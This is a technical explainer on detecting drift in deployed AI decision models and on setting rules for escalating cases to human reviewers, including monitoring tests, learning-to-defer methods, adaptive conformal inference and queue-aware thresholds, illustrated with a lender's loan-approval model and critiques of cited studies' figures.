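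A betting scheme avoids this problem. The lender starts with an imaginary $1, doubles it after each error and multiplies it by 0.947 after each correct decision. These multipliers are the CUSUM steps without the logarithm. At a 5% error rate the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1, so the game is fair, and a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of turning $1 into $20, however long she plays. The lender can therefore check the balance after every case and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

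The guarantee makes detection slower. The balance shrinks during stable periods, so after 1,000 normal cases it would typically take about 950 cases at the higher error rate to reach $20. Farran's PITMonitor divides the starting dollar among many bets, one starting at each possible case, and puts 1/(t(t + 1)) of a dollar on the bet that starts at case t. If the lender divided its dollar this way, the bet starting at case 1,000 would begin with about a millionth of a dollar and need roughly 800 cases, compared with 240 for the CUSUM.

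PITMonitor bets on where each outcome falls within the range the model predicted. Farran compared it with seven other detectors, at their default settings, on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 stable cases followed by a change. The table shows four of the eight detectors.

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm before the change | Average delay, sudden change everywhere | Average delay, change that begins in part of the data |
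|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 cases | 1,919 cases |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 cases | 115 cases |
| DDM (an older error-rate monitor) | 9.2% | 405 cases | 2,050 cases |
| Page-Hinkley (a relative of the CUSUM) | 99.6% | 1 case | 70 cases |

ADWIN did better than the method with the lifetime guarantee, although 2,500 stable cases are too few to show how its false alarms accumulate over years. Page-Hinkley's result mainly shows that relying on default settings is risky.

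The lifetime guarantee also assumes that the order of the cases carries no information while conditions are stable, which is often untrue of real data. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran a betting test on forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and similar series, where each value depends on the ones before it. With a nominal 5% limit, about 7 of 135 runs should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes, but the complete system also raised alarms in all 60 of Han and Qu's runs on artificial data without drift. Loans have a similar problem, because borrowers in the same month face the same economy and tend to default together.

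*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) reduces this problem for mortgages. It uses data from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage-finance company, to test models that predict which borrowers will pay off their loans early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance at once, even if the models still rank them as well as before. Xu therefore takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and tests only the models' predictions of which loans were repaid. Suppose two loans have odds of early repayment of 0.04 and 0.01. If exactly one is repaid early, the probability that it is the first is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01) = 80%. If a fall in interest rates triples both odds, this probability stays at 80%. If the first loan's odds become only twice the second's, it falls to 67%.

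Xu ran the tests on data from January 2016 to August 2025. The test for the overall level of repayments raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one left unchanged since 2015. A second test showed that the relation between scores and repayments had weakened for the unchanged model by April 2018 and strengthened for the retrained one by August 2019. In simulations with a constant relation, that test raised a false alarm in at most about 4% of runs. A third test, for whether the relation had become unacceptably weak, never raised an alarm for either model. A lender with these results would correct the level of the model's probabilities but have little reason to take work away from it.

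The lender can also use a test that responds only to increases in error large enough to be harmful. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that raises an alarm only when the lowest plausible value of the current error rate exceeds the highest plausible value of the original one by more than a set tolerance. On ordinary applications, the model's error rate was originally 2 percentage points above the underwriters', and moving the work is worthwhile once the gap exceeds 5.6 points, so the lender could set the tolerance at 3.6 points. This assumes that the underwriters' error rate hasn't changed, which the lender would have to check separately.

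### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

If the risk scores are calibrated, their average estimates the error rate. Suppose 800 of 1,000 decisions have a risk score of 2% and the other 200 have a score of 20%. The lender should expect 16 + 40 = 56 errors, or 5.6%. If the mix changes to 600 and 400, it should expect 92 errors, or 9.2%, and it can calculate this the same day. Averaging separately over approvals and declines gives an error rate for each, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves for calibrated scores in general.

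*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to other measures, such as the share of actual defaulters that a model identifies. They tested it on batches of 500 cases from eight public datasets. On data like the training data, the estimates of accuracy were off by less than half a percentage point on average. On shifted data, they were off by less than 4 points in six of the eight datasets. The worst result was on data from an online tutoring platform, where the model was right only 58.6% of the time but the estimate was about 90%, an error of 31.6 points.

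*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method, PAPE, which tries to repair the calibration first. It gives more weight to old cases that resemble the current ones, uses them to recalibrate the model's confidence, and then averages the recalibrated confidence. *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) reports that PAPE gave the best estimates of the methods compared in tests on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models from US census data. Its guarantee doesn't cover concept drift or inputs unlike any in the old data, such as a loan applicant in a trade that didn't exist when the lender built its model.

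Other methods measure disagreement between models. Nguyen and colleagues' D3M generates many variants of a model that all fit its training data, and finds the one that disagrees most often with the main model. It raises an alarm if the two disagree more on new cases than on almost all samples of old ones. With batches of 50 tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals, where accuracy had fallen, it detected the problem 99% of the time. With 50 heart patients from other hospitals, it did so 69% of the time, with large differences between repetitions. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) apply a similar idea to tasks with many steps. Their system stops at the first step where any of a small set of policies, all consistent with the training examples, would act differently. They prove limits on how often the system stops needlessly and how much it loses before stopping. However, it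 needs recordings of situations that an expert encountered under the new conditions.

Amoukou and colleagues instead train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, and monitor how many new cases it flags. The second model can be quite inaccurate as long as it mostly ranks cases correctly. Their guarantee on false alarms holds only if cases flagged by mistake become no more common after the shift.

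None of these methods would reliably detect the jump in rents. The risk scores, the variants and the error-predicting model all reflect the old relationship between rent, income and default, so their readings would not change. A reassuring estimate is therefore least reliable during a shock that changes how people behave, which is when managers may most want one.

### The price of an alarm

A lower alarm level detects changes sooner but produces more false alarms. For the CUSUM with error rates of 5% and 10%, the figures are approximately:

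| Alarm level | Cases needed to detect the change | Average number of cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 145 | 1,300 |
| 5 | 240 | 11,000 |
| 8 | 390 | 230,000 |

Each extra unit of the alarm level adds about 50 cases to the delay but makes false alarms almost three times rarer.

The right alarm level depends on what the alarm triggers. If it moves the lender's 300 ordinary applications a day to underwriters for two weeks, a false alarm wastes $18 on each of 4,200 applications, or $75,600. It may also take the underwriters away from mortgages. A late alarm costs $12 for each application left with a model whose error rate has doubled from 6% to 12%. An alarm level of 8 is much cheaper than a level of 5. It would leave about 120 more applications with that model, at a cost of $1,440, but would reduce false alarms from about one a month to one every 20 months.

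Automatic responses to alarms can also do damage. In Han and Qu's experiments, each alarm made the forecasting system adapt faster and reset part of its memory. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept this response switched on, and the peak error was 12 times what it was without the monitor. When an alarm is based on inputs alone, examining a few hundred cases is safer than automatically reassigning thousands.

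All these differences are small compared with the label delay. While the lender waits a year for repayment records, the doubled error rate costs it about $1.3 million, whichever alarm level it chooses.

### Getting outcomes sooner

The lender can shorten the wait with random audits. Suppose underwriters decide 5% of the ordinary applications the model has already handled, without seeing its decisions. They would audit 15 files a day, which costs $13,500 a month. Underwriters are also wrong 4% of the time, which makes a change in the model's error rate harder to detect. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they disagree with it on 9.5% of files when its error rate is 6%, and on 15% when it is 12%. A CUSUM on these disagreements, with an alarm level of 5, takes about 330 audits, or 22 days, to detect that increase. If the lender has the staff to act on the alarm, the audits pay for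 themselves as long as such a change happens at least once every seven years.

However, if a shock misleads the underwriters and the model in the same way, they won't disagree more often. Calling employers to verify incomes for some of the audited files would add information that neither had.

Another option is to use early proxy outcomes. For example, a payment missed in the first three months is a proxy for default within a year. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) compares three ways of predicting a slow outcome: from old data on that outcome, from recent data on the proxy alone, or from a combination. The combination uses old data to learn how the proxy relates to the final outcome, then applies that relationship to recent proxy data.

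Suppose that in the old data, 8% of borrowers missed an early payment. Of those, 50% later defaulted, compared with 5% of the rest, so the overall default rate was 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 5% = 8.6%. If 20% of recent borrowers have missed an early payment, the combined method predicts a default rate of 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 5% = 14%, nine months before the final outcomes are known.

In Bansak and colleagues' model, the error of the first method grows with the strength of the shift multiplied by the variation in outcomes that the inputs can't explain. The combined method has a smaller error because the proxy explains some of this variation. Using the proxy alone adds an error that remains even without a shift, since a missed payment isn't a default. The combined method predicted better than either alternative for asylum seekers in the Netherlands and for an early-education programme in the United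 States. But a deepening recession would violate the model's assumption that one period's shift doesn't predict the next. During a payment holiday, the proxy would also stop predicting the outcome, because borrowers in trouble would no longer miss payments.

Even when outcomes arrive sooner, they don't reveal all of the model's mistakes on cases that people never review. If the model starts making mistakes on salaried tenants with low risk scores, nobody escalates those files and the override rate stays the same. Repayment records eventually reveal the bad loans among them, but a good applicant whom the model wrongly declined leaves no repayment record. Audits therefore have to include declined applications and files with low risk scores. An underwriter's second opinion on a declined file is only an opinion. The lender would have to approve a small random share of the applicants its model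 rejects to learn whether they repay.

Purely random audits also find few cases from small groups. If 2% of ordinary applicants work in a trade that has just collapsed, 450 audits a month include only about nine of them. The lender can audit a larger share of files from such groups, but only if it has thought to look for them. It then has to weight each file by the inverse of its chance of selection when it calculates the overall error rate.

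## Choosing case by case what goes to a person

Once the lender knows that the model's errors have risen, it has to choose which files to send to the underwriters. The oldest rule for this comes from C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a classifier should decline to answer. Under Chow's rule, a case goes to a person if the expected cost of the AI's error exceeds the extra cost of having a person decide. An ordinary application costs $52 with an underwriter, including her own expected mistakes, and $4 with the model before any errors. A wrong decision costs $500, so the lender should escalate a file when

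risk score × $500 > $52 − $4,

which means a risk score above 9.6%. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the rule in terms of confidence. If handing over a case costs a constant fraction c of the cost of an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. For the lender, that is 90.4%.

Chow's rule needs only a calibrated risk score and a few cost figures, but it assumes that a person decides every file equally well.

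### Comparing the AI with the person

Learning to defer drops this assumption and compares the model's chance of being right on a case with the person's chance on the same case. Mozannar and Sontag prove that if only errors matter, the best possible rule (the Bayes-optimal rule) is to defer when

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | case).

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost for deferring, so a case should go to a person only if the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than that cost. The lender's 5.6-point threshold for deciding who should handle all ordinary applications therefore also applies to each individual application.

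| File | Model's error rate | Underwriter's error rate | Cost with model | Cost with underwriter | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips contradict bank statements | 12% | 3% | $64 | $47 | Escalate | Escalate |
| Employer may close next year | 15% | 14% | $79 | $102 | Escalate | Keep |
| Unusual income, easy to verify by phone | 8% | 1% | $44 | $37 | Keep | Escalate |

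Following Chow's rule wastes $23 on the second file and misses a $7 saving on the third. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the model's confidence is a sufficient guide only if it ranks cases in the same order as the gap between the two deciders does. This happens, for example, when the second decider has the same accuracy on every case.

In a cascade, a small model passes some cases to a larger one. In one test, the larger model had learned from every available picture of a dog but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. When the small model passed on the pictures it was least confident about, many showed other things, which the larger model was poor at recognising. A rule that used both models' confidence passed on mainly dogs and was more accurate than the rule that used only the small model's. An underwriter who has spent ten years on restaurant owners' applications is similarly specialised.

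The lender can't ask the underwriter for her answer before deciding whether to ask her, so the system has to learn from past files where she is likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag treat "ask the person" as one more possible answer. For each file, the lender's model would divide 100% of its weight among "will repay", "will default" and "ask the underwriter". The training loss, which the model learns to make as small as possible, is

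−log(weight on the true outcome) − log(weight on "ask"), with the second term included only if the person was right.

So training always rewards weight on the true outcome, but rewards weight on "ask" only for files that the underwriter judged correctly. Suppose that 70% of applicants of a certain kind repay, and the underwriter is right about 80% of these applicants. The loss is smallest when the weights on repayment, default and "ask" are in the ratio 70 to 30 to 80, or about 39%, 17% and 44%. "Ask" has the largest weight, so the file goes to the underwriter.

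Training both parts together also lets a simple model specialise. If it can't handle both salaried and self-employed applicants well, and the underwriters are excellent with the self-employed, it should concentrate on the salaried. A model trained without regard to the underwriters would compromise between the two groups. However, the method needs underwriters' decisions on files with known outcomes, including the kinds of files that usually go to the model. The lender's random audits would supply those decisions.

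### A test with fact-checkers

People may work differently when they can see the AI's estimate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured this in an online experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated beforehand. They could also search the web, and they earned more for accurate answers.

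Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI. But when the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, while the AI's answer was no better than chance. When the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better by following it.

Participants therefore responded too little to the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement rather than to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was 50%. *Who Should Do What?* accounts for such changes in effort when allocating tasks. A coordinator assigns each task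 to the AI, a person or human review, while people adjust their effort to the AI's accuracy.

In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues compared five arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, with those the AI decided alone counted as zero.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
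| AI if confident, otherwise people | No estimate for the statement | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People | One of three broad AI estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | AI's exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | No estimate for the statement | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and giving people the uncertain ones did best, and it took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. But it beat the AI alone by only 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases made no significant difference.

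The participants were members of the public, so professional fact-checkers might add more. GPT-4o had no web access in the test, and a newer model that can search would probably leave fewer uncertain statements. An organisation should set its own limits rather than copy the 33% and 69% used here. It can use the same method, measuring how often its own staff are right at each level of AI confidence and automating wherever the AI does better.

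### Why confidence fails after a shift

That method works only while the AI's estimates stay calibrated. Suppose the kind of statements changes, and only 60% of those the AI rates as 90% likely to be true are true. The system would still decide them without a person, although people without the AI's estimates were right 68.9% of the time on the original statements.

The lender has the same problem after the jump in rents. The model gives a tenant earning $5,000 a month an 8% probability of default and approves her. Her risk score is also 8%, below the threshold of 9.6%, so her file stays with the model. After the jump, 16% of such tenants default, but the risk score is still 8% because the model learned it from the old data. Each of these files now costs the lender $84 with the model, but would cost $52 with an underwriter who asks about the rent and still errs only 4% of the time. The lender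 should escalate all of them but escalates none, and the number of escalations doesn't reveal the problem. Lowering the threshold to 8% would escalate these tenants' files, but also those of every homeowner who has the same score and repays as reliably as before.

A learned deferral rule can fail in the same way, because it reflects past differences between the model and the underwriters. It may still cope better with some shifts. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small and a large model on pictures of 100 kinds of object, some with 500 examples each and others with only 50, then tested them on pictures with all kinds equally common. The large model handled the rare kinds better. A rule trained to predict when the small model would be wrong and the large one right sent the large model more pictures of the rare kinds, and performed better than a rule based on the small model's confidence.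 But this test changed only the mix of objects. After concept drift, the rule's training examples would contain outdated answers.

### Escalating unfamiliar cases

Another approach is to escalate any case on which rules that fit the old data equally well would give different answers, such as an application from someone in a new trade. Goldwasser and colleagues developed it in 2020 for single predictions, and Goel and colleagues based their stopping rule for tasks with many steps on it. It needs old cases with correct answers and new cases without them. It guarantees that the system rarely escalates under the old conditions and rarely makes a mistake on the cases it keeps under the new ones, however much the mix of cases has changed.

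Neither part limits how many cases the system escalates under the new conditions. If the new cases have nothing in common with the old ones, it has to escalate them all. The lender's underwriters, who can handle 1,000 files a month, might then receive 10,000.

The guarantee also takes a lot of data. In the basic version by Goel and colleagues, with n old and n new cases, the rates of needless escalation and of mistakes are each at most

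6 × √(6k × ln N ÷ n),

where N is the number of candidate rules and k is 7 for 95% confidence. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 cases of each kind, the limit is 102%, which guarantees nothing. Reducing it to 5% takes about 4.2 million cases of each kind. A system may do much better than its guarantee, but the lender couldn't count on that in advance.

The basic version also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, so it can't help with the jump in rents. The lender needs new outcomes to correct the model's errors on tenants.

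### Correcting the error level as outcomes arrive

Conformal prediction turns an estimate into a range that should contain the truth a chosen share of the time. Suppose the lender's AI estimates applicants' monthly incomes from bank statements, and payroll records give the true figures a week later. If 90% of its estimates have been within $400 of the true income, the lender adds and subtracts $400. An estimate of $3,500 gives a range of $3,100 to $3,900, which is entirely above the lender's minimum income of $3,000, so the AI proceeds. An estimate of $3,100 gives a range that includes the minimum, so the file goes to an underwriter. About 10% of the ranges miss the true income as long as new applicants resemble the old ones, but after a shift many more can miss it.

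Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjusts the ranges after each outcome. It keeps a working error level, the share of misses it would expect if the past were a perfect guide, and updates it by

new level = old level + γ × (target − latest error),

where the latest error is 1 if the range missed the truth and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.02, one miss lowers the level by 0.018 and one success raises it by 0.002. The two balance when there are nine successes for every miss. A lower level means wider ranges, so more of them include the minimum income and more files go to underwriters.

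If employers start paying part of people's wages in a way the AI doesn't recognise, and 30% of the ranges miss, the level at first falls by an average of 0.004 per file. This widens the ranges until misses become rarer. If the level drops below zero, the range includes every possible income, and the underwriters receive every file until enough successes have raised the level again.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses over the first T cases differs from the target by at most

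(0.90 + γ) ÷ (γ × T)

when the level starts at 0.10. With γ = 0.02 this is 46 ÷ T, or 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases and less than half a point after 10,000. The proof makes no assumption about how the data change, so it covers even concept drift. A larger γ adapts faster but makes the ranges swing more between too narrow and too wide.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than those available under milder shifts, because it holds only on average over the whole stream. If a lender has equal numbers of files each month, the AI's ranges could miss 30% of incomes in January and none in February or March, and still meet a 10% target for the quarter. If a quarter of applicants are tenants and the rest are homeowners, the ranges could also meet the target while missing 25% of tenants' incomes and 5% of homeowners'. The guarantee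 also does not apply separately to the files the AI handles alone. If underwriters take half the files and all the misses are in the other half, the AI's ranges are wrong on 20% of the files it handles alone.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily forecasts of how much stock prices would move. They re-estimated the forecasting model every day on the latest five years of data and set γ to 0.005. With a fixed error level, the ranges for Fannie Mae, a US mortgage-finance company, missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, the miss rate stayed near 10%. However, each reported rate is an average over about two years, so it doesn't show how well the method worked in the first weeks of the crisis.

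The update also needs outcomes. Payroll records arrive within a week. But if the lender used the method on its predictions of default within a year, the corrections would start a year after the shock, unless it used missed early payments as a proxy for default.

### When the available people change

A deferral rule trained on one underwriter's decisions can misroute files when a colleague with different strengths takes over. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains the system on many experts, so that it can estimate a newcomer's strengths from a small sample of her past decisions. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one. The method assumes that newcomers come from the same population as the experts in the training data, which may not hold if a shock changes everyone's accuracy.

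In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system keeps learning while experts come and go. After each case, it gets feedback only on the option it chose, so it sometimes chooses at random to learn about the others. In a test on 100,000 news articles in four categories, three simulated experts each knew two categories and guessed on the rest, and the categories they knew gradually changed. The system kept picking experts who were usually right, and its overall accuracy rose during the change.

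The random choices would be hard to accept in lending. At the 10,000th article, the system still chose at random 10% of the time, picking from the possible answers as well as the experts. A lender using the same procedure would approve or decline some applicants at random. Dang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the total excess cost over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the bound on the average excess falls to about a tenth when there are a thousand times as many cases. But they measure the excess against the best single rule for the whole period, and even that rule may be poor after conditions change.

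Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, avoid random choices by starting from an archive in which all the experts forecast the same quantities. Their system learns which forecasts move together in each regime, so consulting one expert also gives it information about the others. Suppose the forecasts of experts A and B each have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 3. If A's forecast is 2 units higher than expected, the system raises its estimate of B's forecast by 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 units and reduces the variance of that estimate from 4 to 4 − 3²/4 = 1.75. The system can therefore keep updating its estimates for an absent expert, and needn't start again when she returns.

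The system consults an expert when her expected squared error plus her fee is lower than the expected squared error of its own forecast. On three real time series, its total squared error plus fees was 1% to 10% below that of the best of eight alternatives. When Montreuil and colleagues temporarily withdrew experts in one dataset, keeping track of the absent experts lowered this total by only 0.3% compared with starting afresh on their return.

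The experts in these tests were statistical models, which can easily forecast every case for the archive. Underwriters would have to spend months giving opinions on the same files to build such an archive. The system also keeps its description of each regime fixed once it is in use, so it could still make mistakes in a regime unlike any in the archive.

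## Moving the threshold when reviewers are scarce

Chow's rule assumes that a person's time is always worth the same, but a shock can make it worth much more. Escalating the 1,000 ordinary applications a month on which the lender's model did worst was expected to save $172,000. But suppose the underwriters already spend all their time on 1,000 files a month from self-employed applicants. If the lender escalates the other 1,000 as well, the backlog grows by 1,000 files a month. After three months, a new applicant waits three months for a decision.

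Reviewers can also run short because the AI produces more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose developers increasingly used AI to write code. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. As the queue grew, the company in effect escalated a smaller share of changes to people. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, but many defects don't lead to a reversal.

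### Charging for the queue

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out when such a retreat is sensible. In their model, cases arrive at random, each with a risk score between 0 and 1. The AI switches at random between reliability states, and in a worse state the same score means a higher expected cost of error. The AI can decide a case at once, or the case can join a queue for a fixed team of reviewers. Each review costs a fee, and each case costs a further amount for every minute until its review is finished. The best rule is to escalate a case when

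expected cost of the AI's error ≥ review fee + cost of lengthening the queue by one case.

This rule adds the last term to Chow's, which is the difference between the expected future costs with and without the extra case. Suppose the reviewers together complete six cases a minute and each minute of waiting costs 0.5 per case. When all the reviewers are busy, an extra case delays each later one by about a sixth of a minute. If 30 more cases join before the queue next clears, the extra case adds 30 × 1/6 × 0.5 = 2.5 in waiting costs, besides the cost of its own wait.

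The waiting penalty rises as the queue gets longer, so the escalation threshold rises too, and the AI decides some cases that it would have passed to a person on a quiet day. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the same rule for a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. In their main experiments, the penalty for a review is a quarter of the penalty for an error, so without a queue the system should ask an expert whenever the model is less than 75% likely to be right. With the waiting penalty included, that limit is at most about 69%, even when the queue is empty, and it falls as the queue grows.

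### When the AI becomes less reliable

A drop in reliability makes errors more harmful, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But it also means more cases will need review in the coming hours, and the threshold may need to rise because each place in the queue becomes more valuable.

Wang and Rachev's numerical example shows how the two effects compare. Ten cases arrive each minute. Their risk scores follow a Beta(2,5) distribution, in which most scores are low and the average is 0.29. The share of cases with a score of at least s is

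(1 − s)⁵ × (1 + 5s).

An error by the AI has an expected cost of 50s² normally and 100s² in the less reliable state, called drift. The review fee is 2. If the queue cost nothing, the threshold would be 0.20 normally (from 50s² = 2) and 0.14 in drift (from 100s² = 2). At a threshold of 0.20, the share escalated is 0.8⁵ × 2, or 66%. The table repeats the calculation for other queue costs.

| Cost of lengthening the queue by one case | Normal threshold | Cases escalated per minute | Drift threshold | Cases escalated per minute |
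|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.6 | 0.14 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 5.5 | 0.17 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.24 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 3.3 |

If the queue cost stays at 1 when drift begins, the threshold should fall from 0.24 to 0.17. If drift raises the queue cost to 4, the threshold should stay at 0.24, and if the queue cost goes above 4, the threshold should rise. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls or stays the same if, at every risk score, drift adds at least as much to the cost of an error as to the cost of the queue.

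The paper's example meets that condition only if drift doesn't raise the queue cost, because a case with a score of zero has no cost in either state. But the condition is stricter than necessary, and the thresholds computed in the paper do fall in drift. After a drift alarm, a manager should still check the backlog before lowering the threshold.

The model also assumes that the organisation always knows which state the AI is in. Drift in the example lasts five minutes on average, but an alarm that needs 240 cases would take 24 minutes to go off.

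### The capacity limit

The example has five reviewers, each completing 1.2 cases a minute, so together they can complete 6. Wang and Rachev give the total as 7.5, which is an arithmetic error. Without a penalty for the queue, the reviewers would receive 6.6 cases a minute normally and 8.0 during drift, so they could never catch up.

Long waits begin well before the reviewers reach full capacity. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses a standard formula from queueing theory:

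average wait = probability that all reviewers are busy ÷ (cases they can complete per minute − cases that arrive per minute).

For the five reviewers, the average wait before a review starts rises from about 13 seconds when 4.2 cases arrive each minute to 37 seconds at 5 cases, nearly 3 minutes at 5.7 and almost 10 minutes at 5.9. *SARC* concludes that an organisation has to choose its escalation threshold and staffing together.

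Raising the threshold can always shorten the queue, but it leaves riskier cases with the AI. Wang and Rachev therefore let the organisation set a limit on the AI's expected error cost. For each state, this limit determines the highest safe threshold and therefore the minimum number of cases that people must review. If the long-run average of that minimum exceeds what the reviewers can complete, every policy either lets the queue grow without end or has the AI decide cases that the organisation considers too risky.

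Suppose the limit is 0.5 per arriving case. The highest safe threshold is then 0.23 normally, which sends people at least 5.7 cases a minute, and 0.19 during drift, which sends them at least 6.8. Drift takes up 20% of the time in the example, so the average is 0.8 × 5.7 + 0.2 × 6.8 = 5.9, just below the capacity of 6. If drift took up more than about 26% of the time, the average would exceed 6, and no choice of thresholds would satisfy both the limit and the capacity.

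Having enough capacity on average across both states helps little during a long shock. With 6.8 cases arriving each minute and 6 leaving, the backlog reaches about 400 by the end of an eight-hour day of drift. The lender's shocks last months, so its underwriters need enough capacity to keep up during the shock itself.

### How much an adaptive threshold saves

Wang and Rachev simulated three policies over 10,000 minutes. One used a fixed threshold, another responded only to the queue, and the third responded to both the queue and drift.

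| Policy | Average total cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The fully adaptive policy's apparent 55% saving is relative to a fixed policy whose average queue, 0.22 cases, is suspiciously short. The queue in this model includes cases under review, and a review takes 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83 minutes on average. A queue of 0.22 therefore means that the reviewers received only about 0.22 ÷ 0.83 = 0.26 cases a minute, or 2.6% of arrivals. The formula for the share escalated implies that the fixed policy's threshold was about 0.64.

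That is a very poor choice. At a score of 0.64, the AI's expected error cost is about 20 normally and 41 in drift, compared with a review fee of 2. The five reviewers would have been idle more than 95% of the time. A queue of 0.22 is inconsistent with Wang and Rachev's statements that they chose the fixed threshold by searching for the lowest total cost and that it led to "massive queues" during bursts of arrivals.

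A fixed threshold of 0.30 gives a fairer comparison. Drift takes up 20% of the time, so the average cost of an error at score s is 0.8 × 50s² + 0.2 × 100s² = 60s². The cost per minute has three parts:

- Errors: averaging 60s² over all arriving cases, with escalated cases counted as zero, gives 1.25 per case. With ten cases a minute, errors cost 12.5.
- Fees: the share escalated is 0.7⁵ × 2.5 = 42%, or 4.2 cases a minute. At a fee of 2 each, reviews cost 8.4.
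- Waiting: each escalated case waits 0.21 minutes on average and takes 0.83 minutes to review. The queue therefore averages 4.2 × 1.04 = 4.4 cases, which cost 0.5 each per minute, or 2.2 in total.

The total is 23.1 a minute, less than the 26.05 reported for the fully adaptive policy. The same steps give the other rows below.

| Fixed threshold | Share escalated | Errors | Fees | Waiting | Total cost per minute |
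|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 3% | 56.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 57.3 |
| 0.30 | 42% | 12.5 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 23.1 |
| 0.27 | 49% | 9.2 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 22.2 |

The total for 0.64 is close to the reported 58.37, which supports the inference about the threshold and suggests that the reported costs are also per minute. The best fixed threshold is about 0.27.

An optimal adaptive policy can't cost more than a fixed one, because it could use the same fixed threshold throughout. The reported policy does cost more, so it isn't optimal for the example as described. The mistake about capacity can't explain the difference, since faster reviewers would make the fixed threshold cheaper too. The 55% saving comes from comparing the policy with a poor fixed rule, so it is weak evidence for the value of adapting.

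The possible saving in this example is much smaller. Even with no wait, an escalated case costs the fee of 2 plus 0.5 × 0.83 for the time under review, or about 2.42. If the AI decided only the cases on which its expected error cost was below 2.42, the total cost would be 19.2 a minute, the lowest any policy could reach. Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.27, an adaptive policy can therefore save at most 3.0 a minute, or about 14%. It would actually save less, because reaching 19.2 would require more reviews than five people can complete.

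Most of the reported saving came from the policy that responds to the queue. Responding to drift as well cut the cost by only another 3.5%, from 27.00 to 26.05. It also reduced severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%. That could matter a great deal in medicine or fraud detection, but Wang and Rachev don't define a severe error. The benefit may be larger when drift lasts for weeks rather than minutes, if there are enough reviewers to take the extra cases.

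### Reserve reviewers

Adding a reviewer can save more than using a better threshold. With six reviewers in the same example, the best fixed threshold falls to about 0.24, and the total cost falls from 22.2 to about 20.7 a minute. That saving of 1.5 exceeds the 0.95 reported for responding to drift, but it doesn't account for reviewers' pay while they are idle.

The square-root rule, a common guide to the size of the reserve, says that the reserve should grow with the square root of the workload. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces the rule to work by Halfin and Whitt in 1981. If the work would fully occupy 100 people, a typical reserve is about 10 more, and for 10 people it is about 3. Large teams therefore need proportionally smaller reserves. The rule allows only for random variation around a steady workload, but the lender's escalations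 may double after a shock.

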